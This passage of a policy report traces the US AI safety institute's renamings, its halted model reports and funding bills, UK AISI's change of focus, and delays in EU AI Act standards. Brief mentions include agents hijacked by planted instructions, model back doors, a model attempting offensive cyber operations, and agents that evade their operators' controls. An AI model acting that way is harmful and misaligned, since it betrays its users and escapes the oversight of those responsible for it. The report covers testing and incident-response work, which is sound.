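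The charter also calls for improvements under "existing authorities", which favours agencies that already have staff and agreements with companies. If the Force recommends that the US centre test models after an incident and publish the results, the centre could gain a clear task and a powerful supporter. The centre will have to compete for the same few specialists if the Force recommends another new office instead.

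## Changes of government, remit and name

A new president or minister who dislikes a programme can change its work without closing it or cutting its budget. This is an *agenda shift*, a change in the purpose a government wants a programme to serve. It is easiest if an earlier government created the programme by executive decision, because no legislature has to vote on the change. For example, if one president founds a testing institute by order, the next can revoke the order, which ends any duties that depend on it alone. The minister in charge can rewrite the institute's purpose in a press release. Managers can move staff to other projects without dismissing anyone, and a senior official can ask to see each report before publication and withhold some of them indefinitely.

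### Research on how programmes survive

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied the federal domestic programmes that the United States set up between 1971 and 2003. They compared the party make-up of the Congress that enacted each programme with that of later Congresses. Programmes were more likely to shrink or end as the party balance moved away from what it had been at enactment. On this account, a programme becomes vulnerable when members of the coalition that enacted it lose their seats.

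A body founded by executive decision is probably more exposed to a change of government than one founded by statute. Congress usually changes gradually, because most members win re-election, but a single election can replace a whole administration.

A centre's survival and funding are poor measures of whether its agenda has changed. The US centre is still open and has received about the same funding each year, so someone would have to read its publications to notice that its purpose had changed.

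Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why some American reforms last after the politicians who passed them have moved on. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines spent so heavily on networks designed for open competition that going back would have been expensive. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but it eroded because the committees and lobbyists who had produced the old tax breaks remained and gradually produced new ones. Patashnik concluded that a reform lasts if it breaks up the arrangements that could undo it and gives people a reason to invest in the new ones.

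Voluntary AI testing looks more like the tax reform, because it closed no rival office and a company can take part without changing much about its business. It has gained some defenders, including OpenAI, which lobbied officials in 2026 to preserve the US centre's role.

### From Executive Order 14110 to CAISI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute two days later. Focus Technica's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* describes the institute as one of the initiatives that followed from the order, although the order did not create it by name. The department set it up inside NIST, which Congress had already authorised to work on AI standards.

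That difference mattered on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Part of the order had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and that requirement ended with it. The institute survived because it could rely on NIST's own powers and budget. Three days later Trump told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy, which put all of the institute's projects in doubt.

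NIST seems to have completed at least one report near the end of Biden's term and never released it, according to a second-hand account in MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). The report covered an October 2024 exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave and exposed weaknesses in one of NIST's guides. The exercise belonged to a different NIST programme from the institute. Trump's AI Action Plan later proposed a similar event, so the new administration is unlikely to have objected to the testing itself.

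*Wired* reported in March 2025 that a new agreement for the institute's outside research partners dropped references to AI safety and fairness and called for work on reducing "ideological bias". In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described a draft announcement that left the body's responsibilities largely the same. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and said the standards behind them would no longer limit innovators.

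### The new duties

The institute's strategic vision of May 2024 set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread safe practices, and to support the institutions working on them. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six duties for the renamed centre, and none contains the word "safety". They include improving the security of AI systems, comparing American models with those of rival countries, looking for back doors (hidden ways to control a model), and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

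The list of six duties kept the institute's voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for dangerous abilities, but omitted the standards for authenticating AI-generated content promised in the 2023 announcement. Some related work continued elsewhere in NIST, where the Information Technology Laboratory was developing tests for tools that detect deepfakes.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre's first report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses old methods for a new purpose. It covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a task. The safety institute had published its own experiments on this kind of attack in January 2025. Lutnick used the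 report to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", but that political conclusion doesn't make the measurements wrong.

In February 2026 the centre began its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST says the initiative is meant to help people adopt agents with confidence, and to ensure that agents act securely for their users and work with other systems. A related request for information on agent security drew about 400 submissions. The initiative would have suited the old institute quite well, since agents that obey attackers are dangerous whatever the body's name.

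By March 2026 the centre listed five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, winning acceptance for American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing could serve all five, but public safety was no longer a stated aim.

### The halt in published model reports

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test their models before release. NIST added that it had renegotiated the centre's earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the department had taken the announcement down within a week.

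Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on 2 June. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies, one of them the National Security Agency (NSA), were to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments with developers.

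A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the centre was still testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. The instruction required no change to the centre's duties, which covered only unclassified evaluations.

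Chris Fall was still the centre's director in June, so his resignation in July cannot have caused the halt. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June to ask that the centre be free to publish.

The halt was also partial. NIST (2026) released the assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The same month, the centre and UK AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

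On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The DeepSeek report had included such results, and the Trump administration had told the centre in its AI Action Plan to research the subject and publish as appropriate. Hostility to Biden's safety agenda therefore does not explain well why this work stopped. A struggle within the administration over who controls model testing is a more plausible explanation for the halt as a whole, but it does not explain the missing censorship results.

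The halt may also have had a real security purpose. Officials cited security when the Pentagon's weapons-testing office withdrew years of public reports. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that a defence official feared adversaries would use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses. The office had also lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. It is legally required to publish its annual reports online, but such a requirement evidently gives limited protection if the people who run the office want the reports kept private.

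### A second name and a line to the White House

In September 2026 Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an executive order directing agencies to use the term in official communications. By 30 September NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), and the centre took its present name around the same time.

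The second renaming changed little except vocabulary. NIST's page for the centre repeats the six duties of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of the Information Technology Laboratory. Published reports stopped between the two versions, which a comparison of the mission statements alone would not show.

Under its new name, the centre issued guidance in October with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents take significant actions without being told to and get around their operator's controls. One of the practices is to share information publicly. The guidance appeared about three weeks before the Associated Press reported that the centre had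 stopped publishing its research.

Two former officials described to the Associated Press a request that officials report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News worried that someone could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but one safeguard against it has been weaker since the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy on 19 August. The new version drops commitments to protect data from suppression, delay and alteration, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The Office of Senator Wyden (2026) raised the same change in a letter in October. Both letters are mainly about census and economic figures, but the policy applies across the department, which includes NIST.

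| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Company safety reports under Biden's order | Stopped in January 2025 |
| Voluntary testing agreements | Continued on renegotiated terms, with three more companies in May 2026 |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Continued |
| Tests of attacks on agents | Continued and grew |
| Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Left out of the centre's duties in June 2025; NIST continues related work elsewhere |
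| Comparisons of Chinese and American models | Began as a formal duty in June 2025 |
| Opposition to foreign regulation | Began in June 2025 |
| Published results on Chinese censorship | Began in 2025; missing from the latest reports by August 2026 |
| Agent standards | Began in February 2026 |
| Published model assessments | Halted in June 2026; at least two came out in July |
| Guidance on AI incidents | Issued in October 2026 |

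### Britain's change from safety to security

Labour won power in Britain in July 2024 and kept the institute that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had founded. Labour renamed it seven months later, on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement.

The government said UK AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start. That was largely true of its tests for dangerous abilities, but the institute had also studied AI's effects on society, and the announcement narrowed its public purpose.

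UK AISI seems to have kept testing models after its change of name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with recent models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. The US centre's results may have been confidential, so this is stronger evidence of UK AISI's continued work than of any failure at the US centre.

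Britain's promised law on the most powerful models has made much less progress. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of these models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

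In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a delay of at least another year. By late 2026 the government had still not introduced it. The change of government in Washington may therefore have helped to stall the promised British bill, although the copyright dispute gave ministers a domestic reason to wait. The broader bill also meant satisfying more groups, including publishers and musicians with little stake in testing models for hacking abilities.

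### Hollowed out or kept alive

Some evidence supports the view that the renamings weakened these programmes. Both institutes gave up or played down work on bias, and the US centre took on duties related more to trade than to safety. Transformer describes the centre as "sidelined" rather than threatened. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. A national security memorandum published in June 2026 named security officials in its section on AI threats and left out the centre.

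The opposing view is that the new names protected the staff and their testing from politicians who disliked the old ones. The US centre needed some protection in early 2025, when, according to Axios, it narrowly escaped large cuts by the administration's cost-cutting team. Paul Christiano, who joined as head of AI safety under Biden, still held that job in July 2026. The centre has lost other staff but added three developers to its testing agreements. Nobody can know whether the government would have closed the centre if it had still been called a safety institute.

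The timing suggests that the new name did not cause the centre to stop publishing model reports. In the year after the first renaming, the centre published its DeepSeek report, drafted new testing guidance and started the agent initiative. Its model reports stopped in June 2026, a year after the first renaming and about three months before the second. The reported instruction from White House officials fits these dates much better than either renaming does. The first renaming did change which questions the centre studied, which mattered to anyone who wanted research on AI's wider effects, but the loss of control over publication did more damage to tests of dangerous abilities.

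Being close to the White House could still help the centre. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Britain's example is also encouraging, because UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI and companies continue to publish weaknesses that the institute finds. But Leung's advisory post is acknowledged, while the reported American arrangement is informal, and nobody has said publicly whether the White House can change or block a finding.

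The centre could answer some of these doubts by publishing a serious weakness in an American company's model against the administration's wishes. Both assessments it released in July were of Chinese models, and reporting their faults supported the administration's case for buying American.

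## Money, staff and legal permanence

The US centre received about $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, FedScoop reports, which pays for its model tests, guidance and comparisons with China. UK AISI has about eight times as much, according to the Associated Press. No law establishes the US centre, so its managers have to plan each year without knowing how much money it will get or whether the department will keep it open.

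### Checking the figures

The $10 million for the American centre is a maximum, so NIST could spend less and still follow Congress's instructions. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes those instructions for 2026, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the centre. A letter from U.S. House members (2026) treats the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

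The British figure is also consistent with UK AISI's website, which has put annual funding at £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is between eight and nine times the American amount. Both bodies can also use resources outside their budgets. UK AISI has priority access to research supercomputers that the government pays for separately, and the US centre can ask for help from the rest of NIST and other agencies.

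UK AISI has reported more than 100 technical staff. The American budget instructions give no staff number, but the $10 million budget sets a rough limit. If each employee costs $250,000 in pay, benefits and office costs, it would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

### How a small yearly budget slows the work

Suppose the centre has a budget of $10 million a year and employs 30 people at $250,000 each. Staff take up $7.5 million, which leaves $2.5 million to pay for experiments, including computing, outside contractors and travel. If the cost of each employee rises by 3% a year and the budget stays the same, the money for experiments falls to about $2 million after two years, a drop of almost a fifth.

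The money also arrives late. President Trump signed the 2026 funding law on 23 January 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. By then the budget year was nearly four months old, and it had begun with a 43-day government shutdown. The administration had also proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, which Congress rejected, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. Managers hiring that autumn had to allow for the possibility of that cut. One-year contracts are the cautious choice in that position, but it is hard to persuade someone with a permanent offer from an AI company to accept one.

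The next budget was no quicker, and on 12 November 2026, six weeks into fiscal 2027, the funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft for the committee's own use. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that the White House was already asking for exceptions in the next stopgap law. Under a stopgap, agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate and cannot start new activities, so even an increase that everyone supports can arrive months late.

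Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the House Science Committee in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. This could help with urgent tests, because recent industry experience is valuable and some people will accept lower pay for a year or two. It suits standards less well, because if tours last two years and a standard takes three, the experts who began it will leave before it is finished.

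Pay limits alone do not explain why Britain has more testers. Most US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $190,000). The two institutes can therefore offer similar pay, but the British one can afford many more people, and it recruits in London, where AI companies generally pay less than in San Francisco.

Testers need spare computing capacity because they rarely choose when a model arrives. A company usually runs its own unreleased model for them, but testers have to find machines themselves for a Chinese model that anyone can download. If there are too few machines, the obvious way to use less computing is to repeat each task fewer times. Cutting the runs from ten to five halves the computing but raises the random error in a task's average score by about 41%, because the error is inversely proportional to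 the square root of the number of runs.

Urgent tests also take staff away from writing guidance. For example, a team of 12 specialists who each work 45 weeks a year would have 540 weeks of staff time. If testing each new model took eight people four weeks, ten models would use 320 of those weeks and leave 220 for guidance. Fifteen models would leave only 60, cutting the time for guidance by almost three quarters without anyone deciding that guidance mattered less. The US centre faces this kind of pressure because its new agreements in May 2026 raised the number of large developers it works with from two to five without any increase in its budget.

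### Authorising a body and paying for it

Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An *authorisation* is a law that creates a body or programme, sets its duties and often names a sum that Congress may spend on it. An *appropriation* is a law that provides the money, usually for one year. Different committees write the two laws, so the House Science Committee can authorise the US centre, but the centre's money comes through the appropriations committees.

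Congress can fund a programme without formally authorising it, or authorise more money than it appropriates. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that the centre has had appropriations since 2024 but no formal authorisation. In 2024, Congress authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, but then appropriated about $9 billion.

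An authorisation is still worth having because a commerce secretary could then close the centre only if Congress changed the law. Without one, the secretary can rename the centre, rewrite its duties or close it by departmental decision. Even with an authorisation in place, a later Congress could appropriate too little for the centre to do its work.

### H.R. 9363

Lawmakers have been trying to authorise the centre since 2024, when committees in both chambers approved bills that never became law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that four senators, two from each party, introduced a new version of the Senate bill in February 2026. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte argued that it was unhealthy for each new administration to start its own agency. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports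 that Kratsios backed him at a January hearing but wanted the centre to focus on standards. By July, Kratsios was also asking for resources for testing.

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a nearly 270-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the draft would give the centre $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to large developers and to the private organisations that would check their safety work. The centre would also have had to license those organisations, so part of the extra money was for this new task.

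The two sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it as a single bill. Obernolte introduced the centre's bill, H.R. 9363, on 18 June. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which its members then amended, includes no fees and provides much less money.

| Subject | What H.R. 9363 would do | Limits |
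|---|---|---|
| Existence | Require the Commerce Department to set up the centre within NIST in 60 days | The section expires after five years |
| Director | Require an appointment within three months | Sets no penalty for missing the date |
| Testing | Allow voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests | Gives no power to regulate or enforce |
| Publication | Let the director publish evaluations | Does not require publication; information from companies stays secret unless they consent |
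| White House | Give the director a place in its discussions of AI policy among agencies | Gives no veto |
| Experts | Allow up to 15 hires at special rates of pay | Caps pay at a rate linked to the vice president's salary |
| Money | Authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | Congress would still have to appropriate it |
| Reports | Require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages | Goes to two committees |

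The bill would secure the centre for five years, which is longer than a presidential term but not permanent. It deals more firmly with vacancies than with a failure to publish. A director could cite the same clause to defend a report against a White House official's objections or to justify not publishing one.

The special pay rates would help with only part of the recruiting problem. The vice president's official salary is roughly $290,000, so paying 15 experts at that rate would cost about $4.4 million before benefits. That is close to half of the centre's current budget and more than a fifth of the proposed one.

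The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on experts. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right amount might be even higher than the amendments proposed, but he did not want funding to endanger the bill.

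Funding stayed the same, but the House Science Committee added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI that carries out AI research to the programme's duties. A programme can become overstretched this way even when everyone supports it. The committee could add duties freely, whereas a larger sum might have lost votes later.

In July, after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Obernolte told Kratsios that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have supported the withdrawn amendment. The full House had still not voted by 17 September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped to combine the separate bills for a possible vote in December.

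Combining the bills could save time, but it could also keep the easiest one, H.R. 9363, from passing. That bill had no opponents in committee, but the package would also include a contested plan to override some state AI laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was by then rewriting the main safety bill in the package and might go ahead without Obernolte. Unless both chambers pass H.R. 9363 and the president signs it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and get it through committee again. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities, which may be more generous.

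### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has much of the legal security that H.R. 9363 would provide. A new Commission could reorganise the Office but could not stop supervising general-purpose models unless the European Parliament and the member states changed the AI Act.

Legal security has not made recruitment easy. When the Commission set up the Office in May 2024, it said more than 140 people would work there, but in 2025 its website still listed just over 125. Many of the staff are lawyers, economists or officials who manage research funding, and only one of the Office's first five units dealt with AI safety. The Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024, and the post was still vacant the following spring. It hired technology specialists as contract agents, who generally cannot stay in those posts for more than six years.

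The Office also buys testing from outside contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of work on assessing severe risks from general-purpose models, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. That tender alone was worth roughly as much as the US centre's annual budget. Contractors can start sooner than civil servants, but the Office still needs staff who know enough to judge their work.

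### Does more money bring steadier publication?

UK AISI has more money than the US centre and has published more steadily. It released a public summary of two years of model testing in December 2025, while the US centre published less and then stopped releasing most of its model assessments in June 2026. Taken alone, these facts suggest that funding may explain the difference.

The centre had the same $10 million a year when it published its DeepSeek report in 2025, when it drafted its testing guidance and when its reports stopped. An unchanged budget cannot by itself explain why the reports suddenly stopped, but the reported order from White House officials can. A shortage of money more plausibly explains why the centre had few reports to publish in the first place.

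Legal permanence does not explain the British record either, because UK AISI has no law of its own and ministers could close it. Its funding is more predictable, since the government's 2025 Spending Review set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29. The technology department can still move money between its programmes, so the review does not fully guarantee the institute's budget, but it gives managers a better basis for a three-year contract than yearly budget decisions in Congress would.

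The British and American institutes also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show why UK AISI's output has been steadier. UK AISI has more money, more computing power and an adviser to the prime minister among its leaders, and no comparable order to stop publishing has come to light. Any of these differences could be the reason, and they may share a cause, since a prime minister who cares about AI safety is likely to both fund the institute and protect it. The EU AI Office is not much help as a third case, because it supervises companies under a law and has less reason to publish test reports.

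A budget change within one institute would be better evidence of whether money limits publication. If Congress doubled the US centre's budget while the White House kept the same control over publication, observers could see whether the centre published more reports. If it hired more testers and still published almost nothing, money was not the main obstacle.

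## Writing the European AI standards by consensus

The EU's rules for high-risk AI are backed by a permanent law and a staffed regulator, which is more than the US centre has. But companies need technical standards to know what the rules require in practice, and JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes those standards by consensus. Not everyone has to agree, but a draft that draws strong objections from several countries or interest groups usually goes back for more work.

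### From request to legal effect

The Commission asked for the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024, so the experts started work while legislators were still changing the requirements. In 2025 the Commission replaced its request with a version based on the final law. The Commission can therefore delay the standards itself, by asking late or by changing the request after drafting has begun.

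JTC 21 assigns each subject to one of its five working groups. An editor prepares a text, members comment on it, and the editor proposes an answer to every comment. Members who dislike an answer can ask the group to reconsider. The process is slow even when it goes well. For a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, members received the editor's answers in December 2025, had until 4 January to object, and met on 7 and 9 January to settle the objections. These dates come from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates for the committee.

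The Commission reviews each draft before the public enquiry. Its officials have no vote in JTC 21, but a draft they consider inadequate is unlikely to gain legal effect, so the experts have good reason to fix it then.

In the public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft. The draft needs the support of enough countries and enough of the population-weighted vote, so a few large countries can defeat a text that most members support. The committee then considers the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final version.

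After CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, the European Commission assesses it against a checklist, which it described in a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. The standard has to fit the law without reinterpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices and describe tests that others can repeat. Its requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. That criterion suits standards for lifts or toys better than a standard for a company's quality management system.

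Even after the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first to complete the procedure. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of its formal vote.

| Step | Who can delay it | What happened with EN 18286 |
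|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | Sent in May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 who keep objecting | Took until autumn 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Ended in January 2026 without enough votes on either count |
| Comment resolution | Anyone who asks the committee to reconsider | 1,288 comments, with a five-day meeting in London in March |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
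| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | Legal effect on 14 October 2026 |

The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision 2026/2274 and announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on Ingenieros.es.

The process took almost 41 months. Most of that time went into producing a draft that the committee was willing to show the public, and about 29 months had passed before the public enquiry began. After the enquiry failed, repairing the text and voting again took less than five months.

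### Planned and actual dates

JTC 21 missed its own forecasts as well as the Commission's deadlines. In April 2025, when the standards were originally due, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warned of delays and predicted that drafts would enter public enquiry one after another over the summer. In June, two drafts reached only an internal committee ballot, and members sent back many comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*.

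In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. They set a new target of the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

| Milestone | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First draft enters public enquiry | Summer 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
| All requested standards ready | April 2025, then August 2025, then the end of 2026 | One out by 21 October 2026 |
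| Main high-risk rules begin to apply | August 2026 | Now due in December 2027 |

The original deadline was probably out of reach well before it passed. In February 2025, two months before the standards were due, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the documents, and how the documents fitted together. Such problems can take much longer to fix than a wrong number, because changing what each document covers may mean rewriting several of them.

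### The standards still to come

The Commission's request covers ten subjects, and EN 18286 deals with one. The table gives the latest known stage of work on the other nine. Most of the stages come from ETUC's February 2026 newsletter, and the rest from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

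| Subject | Draft | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to the Commission after December 2025; German edition of the draft dated June 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | With the Commission in early 2026; in development in July |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | With the Commission in early 2026; in development in July |
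| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | With the Commission in early 2026; in development in July |
| Accuracy and robustness | One draft for both, numbered prEN 18229-2 until JTC 21 reorganised the series | About to go to the Commission in February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

The risk management standard seems to be the furthest along. The German standards body, DIN, lists an English edition of the draft in *AI Risk Management* (2026) but marks it as withdrawn. Work may still be continuing, because standards bodies also withdraw a draft when a newer text replaces it, and Luxembourg still listed the standard as in development in July.

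In February, a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, JTC 21 had split it into three. This lets an easy part go ahead without waiting for a difficult one, but it could also mean three enquiries instead of one, and so more clearance points. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was in enquiry until February, may help with logging by covering part of what the Act requires.

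### Why drafting took so long

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an AI standards group, attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, an already tight timetable and the standards bodies' limited resources. He also says that a large and varied committee had to reach consensus, and that the Commission was asking for standards on subjects with no established practice.

That lack of practice is probably the problem that more people or meetings would help least. Standards committees usually write down methods that competent companies already use. A committee on lifts can start from decades of inspections and accidents. Nobody has comparable experience of how accurate a hiring tool must be, or how closely a person must supervise it to protect an applicant's rights, so the experts have to settle the method while writing the standard.

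JTC 21 had to write a new standard for quality management, its most familiar subject, although an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023. The existing standard was expected to make the work easier, but the Commission examined it and found it unsuitable. Its purpose and its idea of risk differed from those of the AI Act, which is about harm to people's health, safety and rights.

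The committee is also unusually large. It had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in spring 2025, while Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries. More experts bring more knowledge, but each can also file comments that an editor has to answer. EN 18286 received 1,288 comments. At ten minutes each, reading and discussing them once would take about 215 hours, or more than five working weeks.

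Many of these experts have other jobs, and their employers or sponsors pay for their time. In early 2026, following all the main drafts required 15 days of meetings in about ten weeks, plus reading time. The meetings were a three-day workshop in Delft, four days of reviews in January, the five-day London meeting and a three-day plenary. A large company can divide this work among several employees, but a small charity may have only one person to do it all.

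The EU pays for some of the work, but the sums are small. StandICT, an EU-funded scheme, has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts across all digital technology, or roughly €8,000 each. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all European standards, not just those for AI.

JTC 21 had other work too. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and had 35 in development, many of which the Commission had not requested for the AI Act. Its finished work included a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. Different experts probably wrote it, so dropping it might not have sped up the risk management standard. But the national bodies had to handle the comments and votes on both.

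Smith took part in the work he describes, and people inside a committee are more likely to notice how hard their task is than to notice their own mistakes. He does acknowledge disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. The Commission is also partly to blame because it sent a request before the law was final, although waiting would have delayed the start by a year.

### Medical devices, radios and cement

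Late standards are common in the EU, so not all of the delay can be due to AI. Smith compares the AI Act with several older cases, including medical devices. Manufacturers of those devices had to wait for harmonised standards under new EU rules, and meanwhile relied on "state-of-the-art" standards, which reflect good current practice but do not bring a presumption of conformity.

The closest match to the AI Act is the EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, which also had to wait for their standards. The EU introduced these obligations for connected devices before any harmonised standard covered them. Without one, nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying an approved outside body to check products they would otherwise have assessed themselves. The EU postponed the obligations from August 2024 to August 2025, and the standards, a series called EN 18031, gained legal effect in 2025.

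The revision of the main cement standard, EN 197-1, has lasted more than ten years. Cement is an old and well-understood product, which suggests that the European system can produce very long delays even without new technology. JTC 21's overrun of a year and a half is modest by comparison, but cement makers could keep using the old standard while they waited, whereas AI companies had no earlier standard to use.

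Smith picked these cases because they were late, so they cannot show how often European standards arrive on time. They do suggest that the procedure causes much of the AI delay, since similar problems appear in very different products. The lack of settled practice, the concern with fundamental rights and the size of the committee are more specific to AI. These affect drafting most, and drafting took up most of the time spent on EN 18286.

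### The fast track

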